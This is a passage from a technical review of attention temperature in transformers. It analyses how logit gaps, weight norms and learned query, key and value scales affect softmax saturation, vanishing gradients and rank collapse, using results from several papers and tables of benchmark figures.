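Theory doesn't rule out 1/√d. *Infinite Limits of Multi-head Transformer Dynamics* (2024) finds that, as d becomes very large, training can change the logits by a constant amount under either 1/√d or 1/d scaling, but the queries and keys move less under 1/√d. Shifting every component by ε in an aligned direction changes the raw score by about εd. To change a logit by 1, ε must be about 1 with T = d, but only about 1/√d with T = √d. Only the 1/d rule therefore lets individual components change by a constant amount, which the paper argues is not strictly necessary for a head to learn.

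*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) finds a greater risk in 1/√d scaling. Its models fix the length of queries and keys and multiply their cosine by √d, which is equivalent to T = √d for vectors of length √d. The logits start at order 1, but training can move them by as much as order √d. The paper keeps the factor because its head dimension is fixed, and notes that the factor would have to be removed if d grew. The two results are compatible because the logit change stays bounded when components move by only 1/√d, but not when a query rotates fully towards a key.

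A drawback of the 1/d rule is that attention is nearly uniform at the start of training. For d = 64, the initial logit spread is 0.125, so a row of 1,024 random logits has about 1,008 effective keys. *u-μP* (2024), which combines μP with a scheme for keeping all signals at unit scale, reports the same effect at initialisation. Each head then computes something close to a running average of the values, so the outputs for neighbouring tokens become correlated.

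Lingle (2024), in *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer*, trained 24-layer language models at three widths with each divisor. The head dimension was always 128, so T was either 128 or √128 ≈ 11.3. The table gives the best validation loss over five learning rates, and the loss at a base learning rate of 1/16, which is four times the best rate for T = 128.

| Width | Best loss, T = 128 | Best loss, T = 11.3 | Loss at 1/16, T = 128 | Loss at 1/16, T = 11.3 |
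|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.695 | 3.758 | 3.884 | 4.140 |
| 512 | 2.953 | 2.962 | 3.221 | 3.449 |
| 2,048 | 2.511 | 2.525 | 2.563 | 3.306 |

The higher temperature, T = 128, gave a slightly lower best loss at every width. At the largest width, it also made training much more tolerant of a high learning rate. The same learning rate was best for all three models at T = 128, but at T = 11.3 the smallest model did best with a learning rate four times lower than the others, so the best learning rate no longer transferred between models.

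Limited numerical precision explains at least part of that failure. Lingle stored activations and gradients in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant decimal digits. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so large logits are rounded coarsely. When Lingle repeated the smallest model with T = 11.3 in 32-bit precision, averaging over three runs, the best learning rate moved back to the shared one, and the loss at that rate fell from 3.893 to 3.719.

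The main comparison tests a constant factor of 11.3, so it doesn't show how T should scale with d. Lingle also tried heads of 32 components at the two smaller widths, and again T = d gave a slightly lower loss. But at width 128 the difference between single runs was 0.038, and repeated runs with T = 32 varied by about as much. Testing the scaling rule would require tuning the constant at one head dimension and then keeping it fixed at several others.

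### Separating the weight norms from the gap

Zhang and colleagues split the gap into the size of the weight matrices and everything else. They measure the size of W_Q by τ_Q, the sum of its singular values, and write W_Q = τ_Q W̄_Q, where W̄_Q has size 1. They treat W_K in the same way. Every raw score contains one factor of W_Q and one of W_K, so it equals τ_Q τ_K times the score that the normalised matrices would give. Let γ be the gap between the two largest of these normalised scores in a row. Multiplying every score by the same positive number multiplies the gap by that number, so with T = √d,

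g = (τ_Q τ_K / √d) γ.

The weight norms thus act as query and key scales. Substituting this into the earlier bound gives

‖J‖ ≤ 2(n − 1) exp(−τ_Q τ_K γ/√d).

Doubling both norms therefore quadruples the gap. For example, a gap of 1 becomes 4, and the factor e^(−g) falls from 0.37 to 0.018. This holds only if γ stays the same, meaning the weights grow without changing direction.

The gap need not shrink as heads get larger, despite the √d in the denominator, because the norms and γ also depend on d. For example, square random matrices whose entries have variance 1/d, as in a one-head model with unit-variance queries and keys, have singular values that average about 0.85, so τ_Q and τ_K are each about 0.85d. Going from d = 64 to d = 256 raises τ_Q τ_K/√d from about 370 to 2,950. The mean gap for 1,024 random tokens is about 0.27 in both cases, so γ must fall from 0.0007 to 0.00009. If queries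 and keys are aligned, the gap can grow as √d.

Zhang and colleagues define γ in two ways. In their main text, γ includes the factor 1/√d, while in their proof, as in the formula above, the factor is outside γ. The value of γ also depends on the choice of matrix norm.

LAMB, an earlier optimiser, adjusts its steps according to the ℓ2 norm, which combines all the entries of a matrix, and it often failed to limit the largest logit in the middle layers. *MERIT* (2025) attributes this to the large difference between a matrix's largest entry and its ℓ2 norm. Its optimiser, designed for training with large batches, uses the largest entries of W_Q and W_K instead.

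Large weight norms allow a large gap but do not guarantee one. W_Q and W_K can grow in directions that do not contribute to the query-key dot products, or their growth can raise the two highest scores equally. In both cases τ_Q τ_K rises while the gap stays the same.

### Growth of the weights during training

Weight norms can grow even when the loss gives no direct reason for it. Suppose that each update has length δ and is perpendicular to the current weights W. By Pythagoras' theorem, each step then adds δ² to the squared norm, and after t steps

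‖W_t‖² = ‖W_0‖² + tδ².

The norm eventually grows like √t. Weight decay counteracts this by removing a small fraction r of every weight at each step, so growth stops when the norm reaches about δ/√(2r). The norm grows faster if the updates point partly along the weights, and grows more slowly or shrinks if they point partly against them.

Zhang and colleagues assume in their theory that parameter norms grow during training, instead of measuring the growth. As evidence from real models, they cite Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2021), who observed steady norm growth during transformer pre-training. Zhang and colleagues also derive a lower bound under which the query and key norms grow faster than exponentially early in training. The derivation treats the whole length of each gradient as growth in the norm, but a gradient can also rotate a matrix without enlarging it, so the bound does not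 follow from the size of the gradients alone.

Their experiments with weight decay offer indirect support. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model with and without it. The normalised singular values changed more from step to step in the run with weight decay, as they would if its weights were smaller. The two runs had similar losses for the first 60,000 of 100,000 steps, after which the run with weight decay had the lower loss. The comparison covers all the weight matrices and does not isolate the attention logits.

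Nahshan and colleagues tracked a quantity closer to the gap, the implicit temperature 1/s, during the training of a small RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) with one head per layer. The temperature fell, meaning the logits spread out. Entropy dropped to almost zero in the middle layers but stayed high in the first layers. The fall in temperature could have come from larger weights, stronger alignment between queries and keys, or both. Recording τ_Q τ_K and γ separately during training would distinguish these causes.

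## What do separate query, key and value temperatures do to the gradients?

The logit gap depends on the norms τ_Q and τ_K only through their product, so doubling the queries sharpens attention as much as doubling the keys. But the two changes affect the gradients of W_Q and W_K differently. Doubling the values also changes those gradients, without changing the logit gap.

### Where the softmax Jacobian enters

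Let X be the matrix whose rows are the n token vectors. The queries, keys and values are Q = XW_Q, K = XW_K and V = XW_V. The attention rows form the matrix A, and the head outputs are O = AV. If G_O is the gradient of the loss ℒ at the outputs, the chain rule gives

- ∂ℒ/∂W_V = Xᵀ Aᵀ G_O,
- ∂ℒ/∂W_Q = Xᵀ G_z K / T,
- ∂ℒ/∂W_K = Xᵀ G_zᵀ Q / T.

G_z holds the gradients with respect to the logits. Its row i is J_i b_i, where J_i is the Jacobian of attention row i and b_i, which is row i of G_O Vᵀ, holds the gradients with respect to that row's weights. The query and key gradients depend on G_z and so contain J_i, while the value gradient does not.

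When every row is saturated, G_z is close to zero and W_Q and W_K stop learning, but W_V can continue. Suppose that row i puts all its weight on token s(i). If x_j is the vector of token j and g_i is the output gradient of query i, then

∂ℒ/∂W_V = Σ_i x_s(i) g_iᵀ.

This sum contains only tokens that some query selects. If all queries attend to the first token, the sum reduces to x_1(Σ_i g_i)ᵀ, a matrix of rank one. The head can then learn a better value for the first token but gets no signal about the other tokens' values. If the queries' output gradients also sum to zero, W_V gets no gradient at all.

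A similar split appears when the inputs change instead of the weights. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* bounds the resulting change in the output by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to the norm of W_V, and the second to θ/T times the product of the norms of W_Q, W_K and W_V, where θ measures how evenly a row's attention weights can be divided into two groups. A larger W_V therefore increases both terms, and saturation removes only the second.

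### Deriving the bounds

Zhang and colleagues give bounds on all three gradients for a transformer with one layer and one head. The scales τ_Q, τ_K and τ_V are the sums of the singular values of the three matrices, so each scale is at least its matrix's largest singular value. If R is the largest singular value of X, then the norm of K is at most Rτ_K, and similar limits hold for Q and V.

The query gradient is a product, so its norm is at most the product of the norms of its factors:

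‖∂ℒ/∂W_Q‖ ≤ (R/√d) · ‖G_z‖ · Rτ_K.

The logit gradients satisfy

‖G_z‖ ≤ max_i ‖J_i‖ · ‖G_O‖ · Rτ_V.

The norm of each J_i is at most 2(n − 1)e^(−γτ_Qτ_K/√d), where γ is now the smallest normalised gap of any row. The output gradient is at most a constant times e^(−ωτ_V), where ω measures how clearly the model's predictions favour the correct tokens. Multiplying these together gives

- ‖∂ℒ/∂W_Q‖ ≤ C τ_K τ_V e^(−ωτ_V) e^(−γτ_Qτ_K/√d),
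- ‖∂ℒ/∂W_K‖ ≤ C τ_Q τ_V e^(−ωτ_V) e^(−γτ_Qτ_K/√d),
- ‖∂ℒ/∂W_V‖ ≤ C_V e^(−ωτ_V).

The constants C and C_V depend on the inputs, the row length and the output layer, but not on the three scales. The query bound contains τ_K because a query's gradient is built from keys, and the key bound contains τ_Q because a key's gradient is built from queries.

If the gap is 4 and γ and ω stay fixed, doubling τ_Q raises the gap to 8, which multiplies the exponential by e^(−4), or about 1/55. The query bound falls by that factor, but the key bound falls only about 27-fold because its prefactor τ_Q doubles.

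| Change | New gap | Query bound falls by | Key bound falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ_Q doubles | 8 | 55 | 27 |
| τ_K doubles | 8 | 27 | 55 |
| Both double | 16 | 81,000 | 81,000 |

Actual gradients can follow these ratios closely. In the three-token example, raising the query scale from 4 to 8 at T = 2 also widens the gap from 4 to 8. The gradient shrinks 53-fold at the scaled query and 27-fold at token 1's key.

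The bounds are much less accurate about absolute size. They use the sum of the singular values, which can be far larger than the largest singular value, although the derivation needs only the largest. For a random 64 × 64 matrix with entries of variance 1/64, the sum is about 54 and the largest singular value is about 2, so each τ in a prefactor is about 27 times too large.

The difference between queries and keys also depends on whether τ_Q is part of W_Q, as it is in these bounds. If a model instead keeps τ_Q as a separate multiplier in front of a matrix of fixed size, the chain rule multiplies that matrix's gradient by τ_Q. Doubling τ_Q then lowers both bounds 27-fold.

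### Does natural text permit the output margin?

The factor e^(−ωτ_V) comes from a second softmax, which turns the model's output scores into probabilities for the next token. In the one-layer model, a fixed matrix maps the head outputs directly to N scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, so the scores are proportional to τ_V. The margin ω is the smallest value, over all positions, of the correct token's score minus the highest wrong token's score, with this difference divided by τ_V.

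The argument that limited the trailing attention weights now limits the probability of a wrong prediction. If p is the probability of the correct token, then

1 − p ≤ (N − 1)e^(−ωτ_V).

The gradient at the output scores of one position is proportional to the difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot vector for the correct token. That difference has length at most √2(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct token, so it shrinks exponentially as the values grow. The decay requires ω to be positive, meaning that the model ranks the correct token first at every position.

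A model cannot have a positive margin on every example in natural text. Many texts begin with "The" and continue with different words, but a model given only "The" produces one set of scores, so at most one continuation can score highest. A positive margin on every example is possible when each input has a single right answer, as in modular arithmetic, or when a model has memorised a small dataset without such conflicts.

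Zhang and colleagues assume the margin only for the slow, late phase of training, on the grounds that minimising cross-entropy tends to separate the classes. Their own loss curves show how little the assumption can contribute. The loss at a position is −log p. If the average loss is ℓ, at least one position has p ≤ e^(−ℓ), so the inequality above requires

(N − 1)e^(−ωτ_V) ≥ 1 − e^(−ℓ).

Their small GPT-2 model entered the slow phase at a validation loss of about 4.0. If its training loss was similar, the right-hand side is 0.98. Since 1 − p cannot exceed 1, the margin tightens the bound by at most 2 per cent.

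Stronger models gain little more. The 15-billion-parameter baseline in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached an average test perplexity of 6.03. Perplexity is e^ℓ, so the right-hand side is still 0.83.

Without the margin, one can replace the output factor by a constant because the difference between prediction and answer is never longer than √2. The query bound then becomes a constant times

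τ_K τ_V e^(−γτ_Qτ_K/√d).

Attention saturation still drives this to zero, but the bound on the value gradient no longer shrinks as τ_V grows. Doubling τ_V also doubles the query and key bounds instead of eventually reducing them, because moving attention between larger values changes the output more. In a full transformer, the link between τ_V and the output scores is weaker still, because other heads, later layers and normalisation lie between them.

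A large attention margin γ is also hard to achieve, because γ is the smallest gap across all rows. In an untrained head with a mean gap of 0.27, the smallest gap among 1,024 rows is typically about 0.0003. One such near-tie makes the bound for the whole matrix almost useless, even if every other row is saturated. Applying the bound to each row separately avoids this problem. Near-tied rows contribute most of the query and key gradients, and saturated rows contribute almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues use the minimum because their convergence theorem needs one bound for the whole matrix.

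### Temperatures that depend on the token

The scales so far have been the same for every token, but a model can also learn to choose a scale from the token or the context. *Learning When to Concentrate or Divert Attention* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2018) did this for recurrent translation models before such temperatures appeared in transformers. Its model chose a temperature between 1/4 and 4 for each word it generated. It used low temperatures for content words such as "nuclear", which have a direct counterpart in the source sentence, and high ones for function words such as "to" and "from".

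The learned temperature raised the average score for Chinese–English translation from 34.91 to 37.85 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, and for English–Vietnamese from 26.93 to 29.12. Lin and colleagues also tried fixed temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 on English–Vietnamese, and all did worse than the learned one.

Selective Self-Attention (SSA), the method Zhang, Chang and colleagues propose in *Selective Attention*, brings the idea to transformers. These authors are a different group from the one that derived the bounds. SSA multiplies each query and each value by a learned number

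τ(x) = tanh(f(x)) + 1 + σ(α) log n,

where x is the token's vector, f is a small neural network, σ is the sigmoid function, α is a learned parameter and n is the token's position. The last term offsets the flattening of attention in long texts. The full version adds about 5 per cent more parameters. A cheaper one reuses W_Q and W_V inside f and adds less than 0.5 per cent.

A query scale multiplies a whole attention row by one number, while a key scale multiplies one column of the logit matrix. In the three-token example, at T = 2:

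| Change | Attention weights | Head output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.755, 0.335) |
| Query scale 2 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | (0.883, 0.133) |
| Key scale 2 for token 2 | 0.259, 0.705, 0.035 | (0.295, 0.741) |
| Value scale 0 for token 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | (0.090, 0.335) |

A positive query scale sharpens or flattens the row of attention weights but keeps the keys in the same order. The key scale moves token 2 from second place to first. The value scale does not change the attention weights, but it removes token 1's contribution to the output.

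SSA leaves the keys unscaled because Zhang, Chang and colleagues want the angle between query and key to decide which token receives more attention. In ordinary attention, a long key can already outscore a shorter one that is better aligned with the query, and a key scale would make this easier to learn.

The formula for τ(x) also limits how far SSA can suppress a value. The scale is always positive because tanh is always above −1. If σ(α) is 1/2, the scale of the 500th token lies between 3.1 and 5.1, so its value can shrink by at most about 40 per cent relative to a neighbour's. SSA can suppress a value almost completely only early in a text or when σ(α) is close to zero.

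### Can a learned temperature undo saturation?

A model that can choose its own temperature might seem able to leave a saturated state by raising it. But the gradient that would tell it to do so also passes through J. If b_j is the gradient at weight j and b̄ is the weighted average of these gradients over the row, the gradient of a row's query scale is

∂ℒ/∂τ_Q = (1/τ_Q) Σ_j a_j (b_j − b̄) z_j.

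The sum is the covariance between the logits and the gradients with respect to the attention weights, where token j has probability a_j. It is zero when one token has all the weight. In the three-token example, the derivative is 0.42 at a query scale of 1. Its sign is correct, because most of the weight is on the wrong token and a smaller scale would lower the loss. At a scale of 8, the derivative is 0.0007, about 630 times smaller.

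In SSA, all tokens share the network f, so gradients from unsaturated rows can still change the scale of a saturated one. This helps only if those gradients push the scale in the direction the saturated row needs.

A value scale does not have this problem because its derivative for token j, Σ_i a_ij (g_i · v_j), does not contain J. Here a_ij is the weight that query i gives to token j. In the same saturated row, the derivative for token 1's value scale is almost exactly 1, about 1,500 times larger than that for the query scale. The head can therefore learn to reduce the contribution of a token it wrongly attends to, even while the attention weight stays the same. However, the value scale depends on the token and not on the query, so reducing it also weakens that token for queries that should attend to it.

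### Why a query scale can reduce weight norms

Zhang, Chang and colleagues give a different theoretical reason for scaling queries. Words with similar meanings may need very different attention patterns. Their example is "Hinton" and "scientist", where the name should attend to a few specific words and the general noun to more of them. Let W = W_Q W_Kᵀ, and let a and b be the unit-length vectors of the specific and the general token. They use the length of Wᵀa as a measure of how sharply a token can attend. If this length must be at least L_a for the first token and at most L_b for the second, their lemma states that

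‖W‖ ≥ (L_a − L_b) / ‖a − b‖.

This holds because the length of Wᵀ(a − b) is at least L_a − L_b, by the triangle inequality, and at most ‖W‖ times the length of a − b.

Suppose that the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so that they lie 0.2 apart, and that L_a is 10 and L_b is 2. Then ‖W‖ must be at least 40. With a query scale, the model can use scales of 10 and 2 with a W of norm 1.

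When Zhang, Chang and colleagues trained a Pythia language model from scratch, the average norm of W was about three times larger without query scaling than with it. They argue that large weights can cause several problems, including slower training through a vanishing softmax derivative. The lemma does not establish this, because J depends only on the attention weights. Two models that produce the same attention row have the same J, whether the sharpness comes from W or from a separate scale. Part of the drop in the norm may occur because query scaling supplies some of the scale that W would otherwise provide. At the 500th token, with σ(α) = 1/2, the position term alone contributes a scale of about 4, enough to make up for a threefold smaller W.

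The measured attention was sharper with SSA. The paper's spikiness score, which is the effective number of keys divided by the row length, averaged 0.26 with query scaling and 0.39 without, or about 260 and 390 effective keys in a row of 1,000. A typical row in either model was therefore far from saturated, though some rows may have been very sharp. The experiment shows that query scaling allows sharper attention with smaller weights. It did not measure gradients, so it does not show that query scaling prevents them from vanishing.

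Two small experiments illustrate what the scales can express. In one, each of eight tokens should attend equally to itself and its neighbours in a graph. The total error in the learned attention map was 0.358 with query scaling and 0.543 without. The learned temperature rose from 0.002 for a token that should attend only to itself to 0.751 for one with four targets. But the model had a separate temperature for each number of targets, so it did not have to learn which tokens belonged together.

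In the other, a model had to recover a signal present in only a quarter of the tokens. Ordinary attention had a squared error of 1.390. Adding a value gate reduced the error to 0.071, and an estimator that knew which tokens carried the signal had an error of 0.003. The gate was a fixed threshold chosen by hand, so the result shows that a good value gate helps, but not that training would find one.

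### Benchmarks and the ablation by query, key and value

SSA improved every model in the main comparison. The table gives perplexity on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the average of seven accuracy scores on language and reasoning tests.

| Model | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, SSA | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained from scratch | 35.81 | 33.53 | 34.9% | 36.2% |
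| Pythia-160M, trained from scratch | 27.94 | 26.91 | 38.9% | 40.5% |
| Pythia-410M, trained from scratch | 22.52 | 21.40 | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 19.76 | 19.31 | 50.4% | 51.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 12.42 | 10.98 | 63.2% | 63.9% |

The gains were larger on passkey retrieval, where a model must find a five-digit number hidden in meaningless text. Accuracy rose from 56.9 to 74.4 per cent for Pythia-160M and from 77.6 to 89.5 per cent for Llama. Llama also reached a comparable loss in 1.45 times fewer steps when fine-tuned on Wikitext.

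There is some doubt about the runs from scratch because the paper lists a single learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 600 times lower than the peak rate Zhang and colleagues used for their 0.5-billion-parameter model. If this rate applies to pre-training, the baselines were probably far from fully trained, and a method that only speeds up early learning would look better than it is.

In an appendix, Zhang, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia with scales on different parts of the head. For GPT-2, the Wikitext perplexities were:

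| Scaled vectors | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 36.50 |
| Queries | 34.83 |
| Keys | 36.44 |
| Values | 35.86 |
| Queries and values | 34.62 |
| Queries, keys and values | 34.61 |

Query scaling gave most of the gain, value scaling added a little, and key scaling did almost nothing. The query gain depended little on token-specific temperatures, since the position term alone lowered perplexity to 34.97.

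The Pythia results show the same order, but their baseline perplexity is 28.78 in the appendix and 26.68 in the main results, although the SSA score is 26.51 in both. SSA lowers perplexity by 2.27 from the appendix baseline but by only 0.17 from the main one. Compared with the main baseline, scaling the queries alone (27.42) or the values alone (27.98) makes the model worse. The GPT-2 baseline is the same in both places, so the GPT-2 ablation is more reliable.

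### Later tests of learned scales

Later work has tested parts of SSA in other designs. In the closest comparison, Qiu and colleagues added gates at different points of an attention head. Each gate multiplies every component of a vector by a learned number between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. They trained 15-billion-parameter models, which use about 2.5 billion parameters for each token, on 400 billion tokens.

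| Gated vectors | Perplexity | Added parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 0 |
| Queries | 5.981 | 201 |
| Keys | 6.016 | 25 |
| Values | 5.820 | 25 |
| Head outputs | 5.761 | 201 |

Keys again mattered least, but values now mattered more than queries. A value gate lowered perplexity by 3.4 per cent and a query gate by only 0.7 per cent, while in the GPT-2 ablation values gave 1.8 per cent and queries 4.6 per cent. Using the query gate's 201 million parameters for extra query heads instead worked better, with a perplexity of 5.953. A value gate with a single number per head, which is closer to SSA, reached 5.808 with only 0.2 million added parameters.

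The designs differ in ways that could explain the reversal. The query gate has no position term, and it cannot exceed 1, so it can sharpen attention only if the weights grow to compensate. It also scales each component of the query separately, which changes the query's direction and can reorder the keys, so it is not purely a temperature. For the value gate, Qiu and colleagues suggest that a gate between W_V and the head's output matrix, which are otherwise two linear maps in a row, lets the head compute functions that a single linear map cannot. This explanation does not involve saturation.

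Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, credit SSA for the query-dependent part of their attention scaling. Their model predicts missing entries in a table from the other rows. It multiplies each query component by a factor that depends on the number of training rows and by a gate between 0 and 2 that depends on the query. In a test with one relevant example among up to 15,000 irrelevant ones, the model kept 100 per cent accuracy with this scaling but lost accuracy with a simpler scaling that depended only on length. The gated scaling also had a more flexible length factor, so the test does not isolate the gate's effect.

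In *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025) also learn an inverse temperature for each query and head. They keep its learned coefficient non-negative because negative values would interfere with the position information in the logits. Their full method replaces the softmax with a function that can assign weights of exactly zero, so its results do not test learned temperatures in softmax attention.

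A fixed temperature can beat a learned one. *Learning to Focus* compares the two in models with 2.7 billion parameters trained on 315 billion tokens. The standard temperature of √128 ≈ 11.3 gave an average accuracy of 55.8 per cent on seven benchmarks, a temperature learned for each layer gave 56.7, and a fixed temperature of 4.5 gave 58.0. The learned temperature beat the standard one only because of its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word. On the other six benchmarks, it averaged about 0.1 points lower.

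The learned temperature tended to drift far from the standard value of 11.3 and harm performance, so the method confined it to the range from 5 to 10. In shorter runs, lower minimum temperatures made the results worse. Fixed temperatures between 3.4 and 6.8 all gave better results than 11.3 in runs of the same length, which suggests that the standard temperature left attention too flat in these models.

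## Can gradients also vanish when the gaps are too small?

In a long row with small logit gaps, every token gets a small share of the attention weight, so the gradient carries little information about any single token. If the token vectors have also become nearly identical, moving weight between them barely changes the output. Both problems reduce the gradients of W_Q and W_K even though the softmax is not saturated.

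### Flat attention over distinct tokens

When all n logits in a row are equal, every weight is 1/n, and the gradient at logit j is (b_j − b̄)/n, where b_j is the gradient at weight j and b̄ is the average of b over the row. If only one token in a row of 1,000 holds useful information, so that b is −1 for that token and 0 for the rest, the gradient at its logit is about −0.001. If the token already had half the weight, the gradient would be −0.25.

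The query's gradient adds up all the keys, each multiplied by its logit's gradient, and many small terms can make a large sum. If we write the keys and values in terms of the token vectors, the sum becomes

∂ℒ/∂q = W_Kᵀ C W_V g / T,

where g is the gradient at the head output and C is the covariance matrix of the token vectors in the row. The row length n has dropped out. If half the tokens are useful and they differ from the other half in a consistent direction, the query can learn that direction as easily from 100,000 tokens as from 100. A single useful token, however, contributes only about 1/n to C. Flat attention therefore hides rare tokens much more than common distinctions.

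### When the tokens become alike

If all the token vectors are identical, C is zero. Researchers call this rank collapse because the matrix of token vectors has rank one. Flat attention moves a model towards rank collapse because every query receives the same average of the values, and adding that average to each token makes the tokens more similar.

Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, worked out the effect on gradients at the start of training. They assumed uniform attention and averaged over random initial weights. The squared derivative of the head outputs is then proportional to

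- n‖x̄‖² for W_V, where x̄ is the average token vector;
- ‖X‖²‖C‖² for W_Q, and similarly for W_K.

For tokens of equal length with cosine similarity ρ, C is proportional to 1 − ρ, so at ρ = 0.99 the typical derivative for W_Q is a hundredth of its size for unrelated tokens. The derivative for W_V is near its maximum, because the average token is longest when all tokens point the same way.

Noci and colleagues' theorem covers the extreme case, in which all tokens entering a layer are identical. If attention is also uniform, the loss gradients of that layer's W_Q and W_K are zero for almost every draw of the random weights. Uniform attention isn't needed in this case, because identical tokens have identical values, so every b_j equals b̄ and a_j(b_j − b̄) is zero whatever the attention weights are. It matters for the two formulas above, which also describe partial collapse. Noci and colleagues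 prove that attention becomes uniform as the head dimension goes to infinity, and their simulations with about 512 dimensions match the formulas closely.

Depth makes the tokens more alike. For a simplified transformer with linear feed-forward layers, residual connections and no normalisation, their results imply that n unrelated tokens reach an average correlation of

(2^L − 1)/(2^L − 1 + n)

after L layers. With 1,000 tokens, that is 0.80 after 12 layers and above 0.9999 after 24. Noci and colleagues propose multiplying the output of each attention and feed-forward block by 1/√L before adding it to the block's input. In the same example, this keeps the correlation below 0.002 at any depth. They also trained translation models with 6 to 24 layers. Without the scaling, deeper models started with more closely aligned tokens and had more trouble escaping that state.

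### Which initial weights avoid both failures

In Giorlandino and Goldt's random-energy theory, attention becomes concentrated when the logit spread for unrelated tokens exceeds √(2 ln n). Below that threshold, tokens become more similar from layer to layer, but a strong enough residual connection can preserve their differences. The minimum strength rises with depth. In 60-layer models with small query and key weights, Giorlandino and Goldt multiplied each attention block's input by a constant before adding it to the block's output. Models trained successfully with a constant of 1.5 or 2, but not with a constant of 1.

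For BERT, with 768 input components and 512 tokens, the threshold corresponds to initial query and key weights with a standard deviation of about 0.068, compared with the usual 0.02. Smaller weights are safe if the residual connection is strong enough, but staying well below the threshold is wise because the transition happens at smaller weights in rows of finite length.

Giorlandino and Goldt write the spread as β√(ln n), which puts the threshold at β = √2. They estimate β at 0.016 for BERT, but their formula uses the 64 components of one head where it should use the 768 inputs that each query component sums over. The spread of 0.31 calculated earlier gives β ≈ 0.12. Both values of β are far below √2, so a standard BERT starts at risk of rank collapse rather than saturation.

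The theory sets no lower limit on the weights, but the gradient formula implies one. If W_Q and W_K both started at exactly zero, training would never change either, because the gradient of each has the other as a factor.

### An image task that transformers half learn

In *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024) studied small gradients during training. Each image in their main task has four quadrants. Two show a handwritten 1 or 2, and the other two show clothing. If the digits match, the correct answer is the type of clothing at the top right. Otherwise it is the type at the bottom left. The loss depends only on the final answer, so the model gets no direct training signal for comparing the digits. A model that ignores the digits and picks one of the two clothing pictures at random gets about half the answers right.

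Hoffmann and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, for 300 epochs. It had seven layers with four heads each, and since d = 64, the default temperature was 8. The model soon learned to classify clothing and then stalled, often for more than 100 epochs. In successful runs, it then learned quite suddenly to compare the digits, a jump they call a Eureka-moment. They count a run as successful if its validation accuracy passes 70 per cent. A ResNet, an image network without attention, made the jump after about three epochs.

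During the stall, the gradients of W_Q and W_K in the first layer were about 3 to 10 times smaller than those of W_V. The tokens had not collapsed, since simple classifiers could identify the digits from the head outputs in every layer. But the classifiers could not tell which clothing picture was the right one, which means the model had the information it needed but did not combine it.

In the failed runs, attention went mostly to the clothing, while the digit patches all had small, similar weights. Hoffmann and colleagues call this locally uniform attention. The whole row doesn't have to be flat for the digit patches to get little gradient, since a patch with little weight gets little gradient even when other patches have a lot of weight. The paper's gradient maps fit this account, with most of the key gradient coming from the clothing.

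If attention to the digits is too flat, a lower temperature should help and a higher one should hurt. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both, as well as a gradual rise from T = 1/3 to the default over the first half of training. They also tested NormSoftmax, an earlier method by Jiang, Gu and Pan that sets the temperature from the scores themselves:

T = min(σ, √d),

where σ is the standard deviation of the raw scores in an attention block. If the scores are close together, NormSoftmax divides by a smaller number and so spreads the logits out. It never raises the temperature above √d, so it does not protect against saturation. For the image models, Hoffmann and colleagues used the variance instead of the standard deviation, which sharpens closely spaced scores even more. Raw scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, become logits with a standard deviation of 2.

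| Method | Main task | Mean epoch of the jump | Main task, nine learning-rate schedules | Harder variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 40 | 3/10 | 175 | – | – |
| T = 13.3 | 6/10 | 181 | – | – |
| T = 8 (default) | 7/10 | 207 | 4/36 | 0/4 |
| T = 8, longer warm-up | 8/10 | 206 | 14/36 | 1/4 |
| T = 8, rescaled gradients | 10/10 | 119 | 5/36 | 0/4 |
| T = 1/3 | 10/10 | 67 | 20/36 | 1/4 |
| T rising from 1/3 to 8 | 10/10 | 74 | 25/36 | 1/4 |
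| NormSoftmax | 10/10 | 28 | 36/36 | 3/4 |

The fractions count successful runs. With ten runs per method, a difference between 7 and 10 successes could easily be chance. The runs across nine learning-rate schedules are much stronger evidence, because successes rise from 4 of 36 at the default temperature to 20 at T = 1/3 and all 36 with NormSoftmax. The mean epochs include only successful runs, so T = 40 can have an earlier mean than T = 8 despite failing more often.

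In the harder variant, the digit and the clothing in each row of the image swap places at random, so the model can't rely on position to find the digits. The remedies worked less well here. Only NormSoftmax succeeded in most runs, and its jump came at epoch 229 on average. The other methods succeeded in at most one run in four, too few to distinguish them from the default. Hoffmann and colleagues did not tune the temperatures for this variant. A ResNet solved it in every run, after about four epochs. In another task, the model had to decide whether two digits from 1 to 4 were in the same half of that range. The default, T = 1/3 and NormSoftmax each failed in all four runs.

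The gradients were small but not zero. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained the default model on the main task for 3,000 epochs, it succeeded in all four runs with every learning-rate schedule.

The experiments show that the temperature matters, but they are weaker evidence that small gradients caused the stall. The models used AdamW, which largely evens out differences in gradient size, so W_Q can move about as far as W_V even with a gradient that is consistently ten times smaller. Lowering T from 8 to 1/3 also makes the same step in W_Q change the logits 24 times as much. Rescaling the gradients of the three matrices to equal size without changing the temperature worked on the main task with one learning-rate schedule, but rarely with others and never on the harder variant. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the imbalance between digits and clothing, which rescaling a whole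 matrix's gradient cannot correct.

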